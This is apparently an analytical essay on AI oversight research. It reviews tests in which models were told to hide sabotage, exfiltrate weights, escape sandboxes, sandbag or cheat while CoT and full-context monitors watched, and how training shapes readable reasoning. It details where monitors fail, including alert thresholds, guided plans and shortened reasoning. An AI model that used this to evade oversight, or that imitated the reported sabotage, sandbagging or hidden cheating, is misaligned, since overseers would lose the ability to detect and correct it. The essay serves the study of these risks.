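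Hiding also came at a price, which the 10% figure leaves out. Under pressure to conceal, the models' success at the side task fell by 32 to 45 percentage points. Zolkowski and colleagues find this encouraging, because either the monitor catches the model or the effort of hiding spoils the harmful work. The arithmetic for Sonnet 3.7 is less comforting:

| Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning before it answers | No pressure to hide | Strong pressure to hide |
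|---|---|---|
| Completed the side task | 60% of runs | 21% of runs |
| CoT monitor caught it, when completed | about 96% | about 10% |
| Completed and not caught | about 2% of runs | about 19% of runs |

The last row is the share of side tasks completed multiplied by the share of those that the monitor missed. Hiding reduced the model's successes by almost two thirds but still made undetected successes roughly eight times as common. For Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives undetected successes in about 6% of runs under pressure. Whether this drop in performance protects anyone depends on how large it is for the particular model, and it would be smaller for a successor that is better at doing two things at once.

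The results also depend on which text counts as the chain of thought. In METR's main comparison, the models reasoned step by step in their ordinary output, with the special reasoning mode off. With it on, monitors caught them nearly every time, because the models began by writing down their plan to disguise the reasoning. Zolkowski and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under strong pressure, it hid its side task about 80% of the time in visible reasoning and only about 25% of the time in its private reasoning. They explain the gap by suggesting that developers train the visible text much more heavily to follow instructions. If so, the gap depends on training practices that could change.

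METR is cautious about its near-perfect catch rate. The models may have written out their plans because the researchers had explicitly given them plans to think about, and a model with a subtler goal of its own would have no such instruction to discuss. This problem affects every instructed test. Griffin and colleagues raise it about their own transcripts, in which an agent may reason about a "side task" that appears nowhere in the instructions the monitor can see. Real misbehaviour would not come with such an obvious clue. An instructed test can therefore overstate how well the monitor works, even when the testers have tried to favour the agent, as Zolkowski and colleagues did by telling it more about the monitor than it would probably know in use.

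### Codebase sabotage, sandbox escape and hidden mathematics

By September 2026, models had changed enough that the old tests needed replacing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested that model, includes three new instructed tests. In each, GPT-6 Astra had to do an ordinary coding task and a secret side task whose instructions the monitor did not see.

The sabotage test used OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI took unfinished sessions between its employees and the company's coding agent, restored the files, and rebuilt the relevant internal services in an isolated environment. It then asked the model to continue the work while also committing sabotage, such as disabling monitoring, transferring protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or deploying an unapproved version of a model. Because the rebuilt services carried out requests,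 software could check whether the sabotage had worked. The guided version gave the model step-by-step instructions for one way of doing it, while the unguided version gave only the objective.

The sandbox test added a similar secret task to 40 coding tasks across 10 deliberately flawed sandboxes, which restrict the files and programs a model can reach. The model had to escape the sandbox and switch off a monitoring process outside it, again with or without guidance. The whole test ran inside a sealed virtual machine.

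For the hidden mathematics test, OpenAI picked problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. The model had to solve one while doing a software job and leave the answer in its code without a monitor detecting the side task. This tests the necessity argument more directly than sabotage does, because the model cannot do the side task without a lot of reasoning.

| Test | Monitor that read only the CoT | Monitor with full context |
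|---|---|---|
| Codebase sabotage | Astra evaded it much more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, especially with guidance and at low reasoning effort | Evasion close to zero against a monitor built for the test |
| Sandbox escape | Astra evaded it even without guidance, mostly at low effort | No evasion |
| Hidden mathematics | Neither model solved the problems unnoticed | Caught Astra every time |

The gap between the two monitors is the clearest result. Astra could often keep sabotage out of its reasoning, but it could not keep it out of its actions. It is hard to make the transfer of protected weights look like routine work. OpenAI itself warns that this would not carry over to subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor safety research, where the actions look much like honest mistakes. In those cases an overseer would rely on the chain of thought to tell the difference, and the chain of thought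 is where Astra had become harder to monitor. (Astra was also much better than Sol at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, and at underperforming on purpose without detection.)

"Close to zero" also depends on what counts as evasion. OpenAI designed the sabotage test's monitor for high recall, with little concern for false alarms, because it wanted to know whether a reasonable monitor could detect the sabotage at all. The company's production system has to be more selective. It ranks the problems it finds and pages the security team only for those with top priority. Astra had some success at staying below that level. In at least one guided run, Astra also started a model outside the monitoring system, and the specialised full-context monitor didn't flag it. A developer could accurately report a high, low or intermediate evasion rate for this one test, depending on which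 monitor it used.

Guidance made a difference in the sabotage test, perhaps because a model that is given a plan has less to write down. If so, the guided result overstates the danger from a model that has to plan the sabotage itself. But Astra evaded the CoT monitor in the sandbox test without any guidance, so this is only partly reassuring. The guided result may also show what to expect from a successor that can plan without writing, since it would be in much the same position as Astra was when given a plan. OpenAI reports that Astra can already do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

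In the sandbox test, Astra evaded the CoT monitor less at higher reasoning effort. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that Astra still tends to slip and mention the side task when it writes more. However, in the guided sabotage runs that succeeded and evaded the CoT monitor, the average chain of thought grew with the budget, so Astra was not succeeding only by writing almost nothing.

The sandbox test found no full-context evasion, which is encouraging. How tightly this result limits the true evasion rate depends on how many successful escapes the monitor had a chance to miss. The upper bound on the rate would be about 7% with 40 independent escapes and about 0.75% with 400.

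The mathematics test is the most reassuring. Neither Astra nor Sol could hide reasoning that a hard side task required. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot do *steganographic* reasoning, which means concealing the working it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion is therefore probably confined to harmful tasks that need no chain of thought. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra*, thinks the claim about steganography goes further than the evidence. He has a point, because OpenAI instructed the model to hide its working, and an instruction is weaker elicitation than training for the purpose. The test shows only that Astra did not hide its working on mathematics problems when asked to. The result is still some evidence for OpenAI's conclusion, because the problems ranged in difficulty and the failure was complete.

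OpenAI also helped the monitor by telling it to look for reasoning about any irrelevant mathematical task. The monitors in METR's side-task tests were given the broader instruction to look for any work outside the main task. OpenAI's test therefore shows that a monitor could find traces of the hidden work when it was told roughly what to look for. A general-purpose monitor might have missed some of those traces.

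Neither Sol nor Astra succeeded undetected, but they failed in different ways. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve on their own, because it had to do two tasks at once. Astra solved those problems, but the monitor caught it. This difference matters for forecasting because Astra now only has to avoid detection, and if the necessity argument is right, that obstacle should last longest. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

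OpenAI ran all three tests itself. AISI also examined Astra before release and found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra actually does so.

### What testers have to disclose

A low rate means much only if a reader can tell whether the testers could have made it higher. That takes more than a percentage and a description of the task:

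- How many prompts the testers tried, how they chose the one they report, and whether they ran it again on fresh tasks.
- Whether they trained the model to evade, how much, and whether the rate was still climbing when they stopped.
- Separate rates with and without step-by-step guidance, and at each level of reasoning effort.
- How many runs the model refused, failed or completed.
- Which model served as the monitor, what it could read, what it had instructions to look for, its false-alarm rate, and what response counted as a catch.
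- How often the same procedure exposes a model that the testers know can evade, which is the comparison Kaur asks for.

Testers can disclose all of this without publishing the prompts that worked, and could share those privately with a body such as AISI.

The item about training is the most likely to change a reader's mind. Suppose a developer doubles the training effort twice and the evasion rate goes from 1% to 6% to 15%. Another developer stops before the first doubling and reports 1%. That number is accurate, but it depends on the training budget as much as on the model. If the rate had stayed at 1% through both doublings, the first developer would have some reason to think it had found a limit, at least for that method. Griffin and colleagues found that miss rates ranged from 6.4% to 23.0% across methods, even at the best level of optimisation they observed for each, so a plateau under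 one method doesn't rule out a higher rate under another.

Some testers disclose limits that weaken their own results. METR said that it had done little to elicit evasion and that its monitors could have had better prompts, so its catch rates aren't good evidence about a more determined model. OpenAI similarly calls the results of the dangerous capability tests in its Astra document a lower bound, because further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more.

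Even a tester who discloses everything has to explain why the attempts in the test are evidence about the attempts a model would make in use. Griffin and colleagues call this explanation a legitimacy argument and regard it as an open problem. A tester who claims instead that the test attacks were harder to catch than real ones would be, so that the measured rate is a safe overestimate, needs evidence for that claim. An instructed agent that mentions its instructions is easier to catch than a model acting on its own, and more optimisation doesn't necessarily remove that clue.

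## Whether earlier low scores predicted later models

OpenAI first published a score for CoT controllability in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, dated 5 March 2026, and the score was low. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, an accompanying study found that reasoning models almost universally failed to control their chains of thought, which OpenAI called encouraging for safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* also reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking had little ability to obscure its reasoning.

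This was a reasonable judgement about that one model, because a model that can't change its reasoning when a tester openly asks it to will probably struggle to hide a plan in that reasoning. But OpenAI released several stronger models later that year, including GPT-6 Astra in September. Their scores show how much a developer could have learned about Astra from its predecessors' low scores.

### How OpenAI measures control over the CoT

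OpenAI's CoT-Control test has over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the CoT, such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words relevant to the problem. The score is the share of CoTs that comply with the instruction. For Astra, OpenAI reports results on three sets of question-and-answer problems and omits the coding and tool-use tasks, because it found that results on the questions closely track those on the full suite.

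None of these tasks involves misbehaviour. OpenAI treats the score as an early warning that models are getting better at shaping or hiding their reasoning.

Scores are only comparable between CoTs of similar length, because a longer text gives the model more chances to slip. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of obeying the instruction throughout any stretch of 100 tokens, independently of the other stretches. It will get through 1,000 tokens without a slip about 60% of the time, but 5,000 tokens only about 8% of the time. If its successor solved the same problems with a fifth as much writing, the score would rise from 8% to 60% with no improvement in control. This was a concern with Astra, which at medium reasoning effort writes much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI reports scores as a function of CoT length.

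Even at equal length, the comparison isn't perfectly fair. If Astra needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 for the same problem, then a 1,000-token CoT from Astra will tend to be for a harder problem, so the comparison may understate how much its control has improved. Disobedience can also affect length. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-5.5 spent much of its CoT discussing whether to obey the instruction, and then broke it. These effects probably can't explain the rise OpenAI found, because the rise was large and appeared in all three sets of problems and all eight types of instruction.

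### From 1.7% to 60.9%

OpenAI reports three models' scores for CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens. In the table, the odds are the chance of obeying divided by the chance of disobeying, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Model | CoTs that obeyed | Odds of obeying | Log-odds | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 1 to 58 | −4.1 | | |
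| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 1 to 5.2 | −1.7 | 14 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.6 to 1 | +0.4 | 45 | 2.1 |

Measured in percentage points, progress seems to have accelerated sharply, because the rise from Sol to Astra was three times as large as the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Measured in log-odds, the second rise was slightly smaller, because the odds of obeying grew about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra.

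Log-odds are often the better scale for a percentage near zero, where steady progress can barely change the score. Suppose a model's control improves steadily, and most tasks are of medium difficulty, with a few much easier or harder. At first the model can manage only the few easiest tasks, so even a large improvement adds little to its score. Later, the same improvement lets it manage many more tasks, and the score rises sharply.

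A prediction of Astra's score from the first two models would have depended on the choice of scale. Adding another 14 percentage points to Sol's 16.1% gives about 30%, while adding another 2.4 in log-odds gives 68%. Astra actually scored 60.9%, so the first prediction is about 30 points too low and the second is 7 points too high.

The same arithmetic also works backwards. If GPT-5.5 had improved on some earlier model by 2.4 in log-odds, that model would have scored about 0.16%. A developer who tested it on 300 tasks would have had a 63% chance of seeing no obedient CoT at all. Three releases later, at the same pace, the developer would have a model that obeyed more often than not. (This earlier model is imaginary, and 0.16% is not GPT-5.4's score.)

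Three scores are too few to establish a regular pattern. Releases are not evenly spaced in time or in amount of training, so equal rises between them would be partly a coincidence. The lowest score is also the least certain on the log-odds scale. If it came from 1,000 CoTs, of which 17 followed the instructions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1% to 2.7%, and the first rise could be anything from 1.9 to 2.9 in log-odds, even if Sol's score were exact. The two rises may also have different causes, because OpenAI found that Astra's controllability, unlike that of earlier models, increased especially during reinforcement learning. A developer can't use the series to predict the next model's score, but it does show that 1.7% was poor evidence that later models would also score low.

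### Problems solved without writing

AISI tested Astra before release using its own methods, and OpenAI published the results. In the controllability test, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Both figures are well above OpenAI's, presumably because AISI's test was easier or used shorter CoTs, but the gap between the two models is again 45 percentage points. Control again weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

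AISI later tested something closer to concealment. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

AISI also measured Astra's no-CoT time horizon on mathematics competition problems and found it was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. OpenAI saw a similar increase in its own tests. Some of OpenAI's tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so the model could not have moved its working from the CoT into other text.

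AISI's December 2026 paper gives different figures. According to 凤凰网科技, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best result among the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. The earlier figures differ partly because 3.6 minutes is for Sol alone, while 6 minutes is the highest for any earlier model. AISI also seems to have raised its estimate for Astra after September, when it had little time for testing. With either pair of figures, Astra's horizon is roughly seven to nine times as long as the earlier one.

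The estimates could be too high because of *contamination*, meaning that some of the test problems, or very similar ones, were in the model's training data. A model can give a memorized answer immediately, however long the problem would take a person. AISI said in September that contamination might have inflated its figure.

A separate estimate makes it less likely that contamination is the whole explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks that were not limited to mathematics and put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved almost every task, which makes it hard to tell how much further its ability extends. But even 8 minutes is longer than the 6 minutes AISI had found for the best earlier model.

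*Think Fast*, an earlier study by the same researchers, used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast no-CoT horizons. Its median prediction was that they could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra passed 7 minutes in September 2026, even on the lowest estimate of its horizon, and may well have reached 30 minutes about three years early.

This is a harder lesson than the one from controllability, because *Think Fast* did forecast growth. It fitted a trend to about seven years of data, and the growth it predicted was still far too slow. A developer who had relied on that forecast might have planned on several more years in which a model would have to write out any plan that takes a person twenty minutes. That assumption was still fair for Sol, which has a horizon of a few minutes, but it no longer is for Astra.

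*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra did much better on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as puzzles and chains of look-ups in which each step depends on the one before. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model needs to write out its reasoning for such tasks, so this improvement weakens their argument more than better recall of facts would have.

A half-hour horizon in mathematics doesn't mean that Astra can plan half an hour's worth of sabotage without writing. Competition problems are short and self-contained, whereas a plan for sabotage has to account for a codebase, other people and unexpected events. The horizon is also the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and evading detection may require a higher success rate. OpenAI has no plans to let users switch the reasoning off, as the testers did, but this offers limited protection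 because Astra sometimes writes little or no reasoning anyway. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, it left its CoT empty or nearly empty more often than Sol did, without being told to.

### AISI's forecast and its verdict

In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues took a different approach to prediction in the AISI report *Loss of Oversight*. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from leading developers, government, non-profits and universities to find out which properties of current AI systems make oversight possible and how each might degrade. They concluded that much of current oversight depends on properties that will probably degrade unless someone intervenes effectively.

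They did not think oversight was already failing. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor called oversight "pretty decent", which is consistent with the low evasion rates of the time. A reader can accept those rates as accurate and still expect them to rise if the conditions that keep them low are unlikely to last.

In December, Taylor and colleagues compared the May forecast with AISI's later tests of new models. Like *Think Fast*, the forecast had the direction right but underestimated how fast some of the properties would weaken. AISI is judging its own forecast, and it is easier to predict that something will weaken than to predict when. Still, asking what kept the scores low gave better guidance about later models than the scores themselves.

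For one of the December results, AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes watched by an action-only monitor. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the sandbox with the weakest protection without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

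The 45% rate covers only the attempts that Mythos 5.2 actually made. Out of every 100 runs, it refused in 64, escaped unnoticed in about 16, and failed or triggered an alert in about 20. Its evasion rate over all runs was therefore about 16%, barely above the 15% ceiling for earlier models' attempts. The 45% rate is more useful for predicting a successor that refuses less often.

Both figures combine skill at escaping with skill at avoiding the monitor. An attempt counted only if the model escaped and the monitor missed it, so a model that is better at escaping will score higher even if its actions are just as conspicuous. Suppose an earlier model escaped in 20% of its attempts, Mythos 5.2 escaped in 64%, and the monitor missed 70% of each model's escapes. The scores would be 14% and 45%, even though the models were equally stealthy. This rise would be as harmful to the people relying on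 the monitor as one caused by better stealth, but it would be a forecast about hacking ability more than about concealment.

The newest model AISI tested also interrupts the upward trend. The model, code-named DERWENT, scored 32% on the same measure, above the earlier models but below Mythos 5.2. AISI has not disclosed its developer. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions.

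OpenAI's results for action-only monitors point in the other direction. In tests without any instruction to evade, these monitors detected Astra's behavior more often than Sol's. This is only partly reassuring. In two of the test settings, Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In others, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol or from a handful of cases. In one setting, Astra scored better only because it hid a violation more clumsily than Sol had, and OpenAI saw no sign that it was less inclined to hide it. A later model could easily lose that advantage by hiding violations more skillfully.

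### Results when nobody asks the model to hide

Controllability tests and sandbox escapes both depend on instructions that few users would give. OpenAI also has a broad suite of tests in which nobody pushes the model to evade anything, but a reassuring result from that suite did not last either.

OpenAI introduced the suite in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In the 2025 version of that paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, "even at the current frontier scale". In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in CoT monitorability for Astra. The two findings are compatible because the first was explicitly about the scale of training at the time. But a reader who overlooked that qualification would have expected Astra to be about as monitorable as Sol.

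In the suite, a monitor answers questions about a run, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor's score depends on both the cases it catches and the innocent ones it correctly passes. For most CoT lengths, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol.

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter CoTs, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. With longer CoTs the gap narrowed, and in several settings it almost closed, so a developer could reduce it by paying for more reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a similar tradeoff, in which the developer replaces a model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run.

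In two settings, though, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. In one, which used health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its CoT seemed unrelated to that opinion. This is a problem for a monitor even if Astra wasn't trying to deceive anyone, because a longer CoT doesn't help if the deciding factor is missing from it.

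### The reply that these are only proxies

Someone reassured by the low evasion rates could accept nearly all of this and still object that writing in lowercase, or solving a competition problem without showing the working, is not sabotage. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI limits its finding about omitted content to models that had explicit instructions, and that AISI has no figures on how often this happens in real use. OpenAI likewise stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still catch nearly all the sabotage and sandbox escapes in those tests.

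This does not hold for sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on coding tasks and avoid detection, the first layer of the company's production monitor flagged only 2.1% of cases, even though it had access to the full run. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

Between Sol and Astra, two proxies for evasion, controllability and the no-CoT horizon, rose steeply, and so did the rate at which the model evaded CoT-only monitors in OpenAI's sabotage tests. Evasion of full-context monitors stayed close to zero in the same tests. This is thin evidence because it covers only two models from one developer, but it suggests that the proxies are informative about evasion of monitors that depend on the CoT and, at least for sabotage, much less informative about evasion of monitors that also see actions.

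OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers its next release, on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for Astra. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes or summarises, GPT-6.2 Astra evades CoT monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests, but monitors that also see the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The passages give no rates, so they can't extend the earlier series, which rose from 1.7% to 60.9%, but they do show that evasion kept improving in what the version number suggests was a minor update. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, so its measured conduct did not improve along with its ability to evade.

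Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should expect its CoT monitoring to have little value where it matters, now or soon, and he qualifies the good news about full-context monitors with "For now". The LessWrong post *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* is more measured. It calls OpenAI's suite the most comprehensive so far, but says it isn't clear how far one can rely on CoT monitors to catch everything of concern.

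There are two good reasons to expect full-context monitoring to stay effective longer than CoT monitoring. A model can change what it writes about an action more easily than it can change the action. Monitors also improve from one release to the next, since developers can use their newest models as monitors, and *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor watching a stronger agent does better with more computation. Neither reason applied to the controllability score, which measures one model alone, without a monitor that improves alongside it.

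But a full-context evasion rate near zero in today's sabotage tests is the same kind of evidence as the controllability score was in March. If the true rate were 0.5% and rose by the same steps in log-odds as controllability did, it would reach about 5% after one release and 31% after two. Nothing shows that it will follow that path, and the reasons above suggest that it will rise more slowly. However, a rate of 0.5% would look just as reassuring now whether it later rose quickly or slowly.

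In OpenAI's suite of tests without instructions to evade, even full-context monitors did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of output, which is also an early sign of change. These monitors are best at catching conspicuous acts, but subtler ones can also be dangerous. In a passage about GPT-6.2 Astra that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, and that such contributions "may look like ordinary work".

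The objection therefore counts against the claim that monitoring has already failed altogether, but AISI and OpenAI don't make that claim. It is a weaker reason to expect the next models to score low. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. OpenAI expects that if future generations of models bring similar declines, it will soon have much less confidence that its current monitoring systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

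## How reinforcement learning and other training choices change readable reasoning

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved its pretraining, changed the architecture and did more reinforcement learning, so comparing the two finished models can't show which change made the reasoning harder to monitor. The cause matters as much to a forecast as the size of the decline in monitorability. A developer can reverse a training choice that damaged the chain of thought (CoT), but if stronger models need less text to reason, the decline will probably continue with each release.

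### What the reward leaves open

In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model receives a problem *x*, writes a chain of thought *c* and gives an answer *y*. A grader, often a program that compares the answer with a known solution, returns a reward *R*(*x*, *y*), such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes everything the model wrote in successful runs more likely, including *c*, even though the grader does not score *c*.

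Suppose a model can solve a type of problem in 1,000 tokens of plain English or 400 tokens of abbreviations, and is right 80% of the time either way. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, both styles earn 0.8 on average, so the reward doesn't favor English. The model may still write readable text because it already tends to, but developers can change that tendency on purpose, by accident, or as a side effect of training something else.

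### Rewards that reach the chain of thought

Training disturbs readable reasoning most directly when the reward depends on the CoT itself. For example, a coding model might pass its tests 30% of the time when it works honestly and every time when it cheats. It gets a reward of 1 for passing and loses 1 if a monitor finds an intention to cheat in its CoT. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average, open cheating earns 0, and cheating without writing about it earns 1.

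When training penalizes cheating that a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor detects, the penalty works as intended while the model still writes down nearly all its plans, because honesty earns more reward than cheating. But once the model happens to cheat a few times without writing down its plan, further training will make this hidden cheating more common. OpenAI found this pattern in 2025. Limited training against a CoT monitor made agents more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intent while they continued to cheat. A developer who looks only at the monitor's flags can't distinguish these outcomes, because the flags become rarer in both.

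Developers can also apply this pressure without noticing. OpenAI aims not to grade CoTs during reinforcement learning, but it found that it had accidentally done so for several models, though not for GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that Anthropic has also reported accidental pressure on its models' CoTs, and suggests that this may be one reason Claude models used to have much more control over their CoTs than OpenAI's models did.

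As a remedy, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see the model's outputs and never its CoT. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can still make the CoT less revealing, in two ways. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to make all its text look safe, including its CoT. Second, a model's answer depends partly on the CoT before it, so an innocent-looking plan makes an innocent-looking answer more likely. Innocent-looking plans therefore precede more of the rewarded answers, and training reinforces them.

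*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* proposes a mitigation for each effect and reports that these improved monitorability in two of three settings, with equal or better task performance. The results are encouraging, but they also mean a developer who follows the rule against grading CoTs can't assume the CoT is free of pressure.

The rule is also becoming harder to follow. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), observes that reasoning models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes the private reasoning harder to keep separate from supervised text. Open models have the same problem. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes how one Qwen model's developers first used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then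 trained the model to answer without any CoT when told to, and finally rewarded it on 20 kinds of task that covered instruction following and human preferences. Either of the last two stages could have changed how the model uses its CoT, even if nobody intended that.

### Shorter text and private shorthand

Reasoning takes time and computing power, so developers have a commercial reason to reward brevity. In the example above, a penalty of 0.0001 per token would reduce the average reward from 0.80 to 0.70 for plain English, but only to 0.76 for abbreviations. Even if abbreviations lowered the model's accuracy to 75%, their average reward would still be higher, at 0.71.

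A model can shorten its CoT by leaving out steps or by packing the same steps into fewer words. No monitor can recover a missing step, but a better monitor or a glossary might help with compressed wording. Most of the decline that OpenAI measured in Astra's monitorability came with shorter CoTs. Shorter CoTs can reduce monitorability even when training doesn't explicitly penalize length. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI tracked two earlier models through reinforcement learning. Monitorability held up on average, but on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the CoTs became shorter and monitorability fell.

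*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) tested whether developers can repair such damage. The study used three models whose CoTs had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It then rewarded each model for CoTs that were informative about the model's output. The measure was *mutual information*, *I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*), or how much reading the CoT *C* reduces uncertainty about the output *Y*. Monitorability improved in all three cases.

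Since the method uses no monitor, it gives the model no particular monitor to fool. But text that predicts what a model will do may still leave out why. A model could write a detailed, accurate plan for a flawed experiment without saying that the flaw is deliberate. The repair is also a form of optimisation on the CoT, so results from a test run before the repair no longer apply to the model, even if the repair made it easier to monitor.

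Shorthand can develop without any reward for brevity. The model is the main reader of its own CoT, and if an odd use of a word helps it reach right answers, training will reinforce that use whether or not anyone else understands it. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, showed what this can look like. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contained ordinary English words, such as "disclaim" and "overshadow", in senses that a reader could not easily work out. (Garbled text does not always indicate a private language. Some open models lapse into strings of unrelated words when people run them with poor settings, and their answers can be just as garbled.)

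AISI examined the legibility of Astra's reasoning before release, and OpenAI published the results. Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5 and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear. The style is still well short of a private code, since AISI could generally follow the reasoning and expected some of the unclear phrases to make sense to a reader who knew the context.

The finding is less reassuring for anyone monitoring agents, because AISI based it on single exchanges and had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in later turns of a long task. Long tasks are where a model would have the most opportunity for sabotage. AISI also noted that outside users receive summaries of the reasoning, and that as many as 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. An outside monitor may therefore have nothing to read, even if the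 original reasoning is clear.

A model's reasoning can also become less revealing while remaining readable. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, Sol tended to describe a forbidden workaround openly as a way around the rules, while Astra more often used mild euphemisms. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but it is consistent with more motivated reasoning, in which a model rationalizes its actions as acceptable. A legibility score wouldn't capture the difference, because the euphemisms are still easy to read.

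### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues published an attempt to separate the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. The models they studied ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. They measured two proxies for evasion rates: what a model can do without a CoT and how well it controls the CoT it writes.

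Training and architecture choices affected different proxies for chain-of-thought (CoT) evasion. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' reasoning without a CoT. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their CoT.

The measure of pretraining quality was *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model assigns each token in an existing text a probability *p* based on the tokens before it, and its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

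Training a model to predict ordinary text better can make it harder to monitor, because part of what it learns is to reason without writing the steps down. During pretraining, a model has no chance to write notes. If a document gives the result of a calculation without the working, the model can predict that result well only by doing the calculation internally or remembering it.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a CoT. The post asks all leading developers to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done. That would be useful for forecasting because a developer knows the perplexity of a new base model before it has trained the model to reason, and so before anyone can run an evasion test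 on it. A correlation between successive models can't by itself show that perplexity is the cause, since larger models with more data tend to improve in many ways at once. For an early warning, though, it only has to keep holding.

Models' control over their CoT is apparently easy to increase. METR (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on sets of 240 examples (about 100,000 to 300,000 tokens) in which the reasoning followed instructions about its form. On kinds of instruction that differed from those in training, average controllability rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but the rate roughly tripled after very little training by a developer's standards.

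This makes the finding about model-generated data easier to understand. Developers often train new models on text from older ones. If that text includes reasoning that follows instructions closely, a new model could pick up the habit without anyone intending to teach it. METR's result shows that this could happen easily, but not that it happened at OpenAI.

Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. One reason, reported by Inc. Russia, is that in some tests, models with more control over their CoTs were no better at evading monitors. The study is therefore stronger evidence about what changes the proxies than about how often the next model will evade. Controllability could rise sharply during reinforcement learning while the evasion rate stayed the same, at least until that control became useful to the model.

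### Why reinforcement learning has had opposite effects

An earlier study found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten in a small open model, The Decoder reported. In Astra, however, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. Earlier findings on whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability are also inconsistent, according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*.

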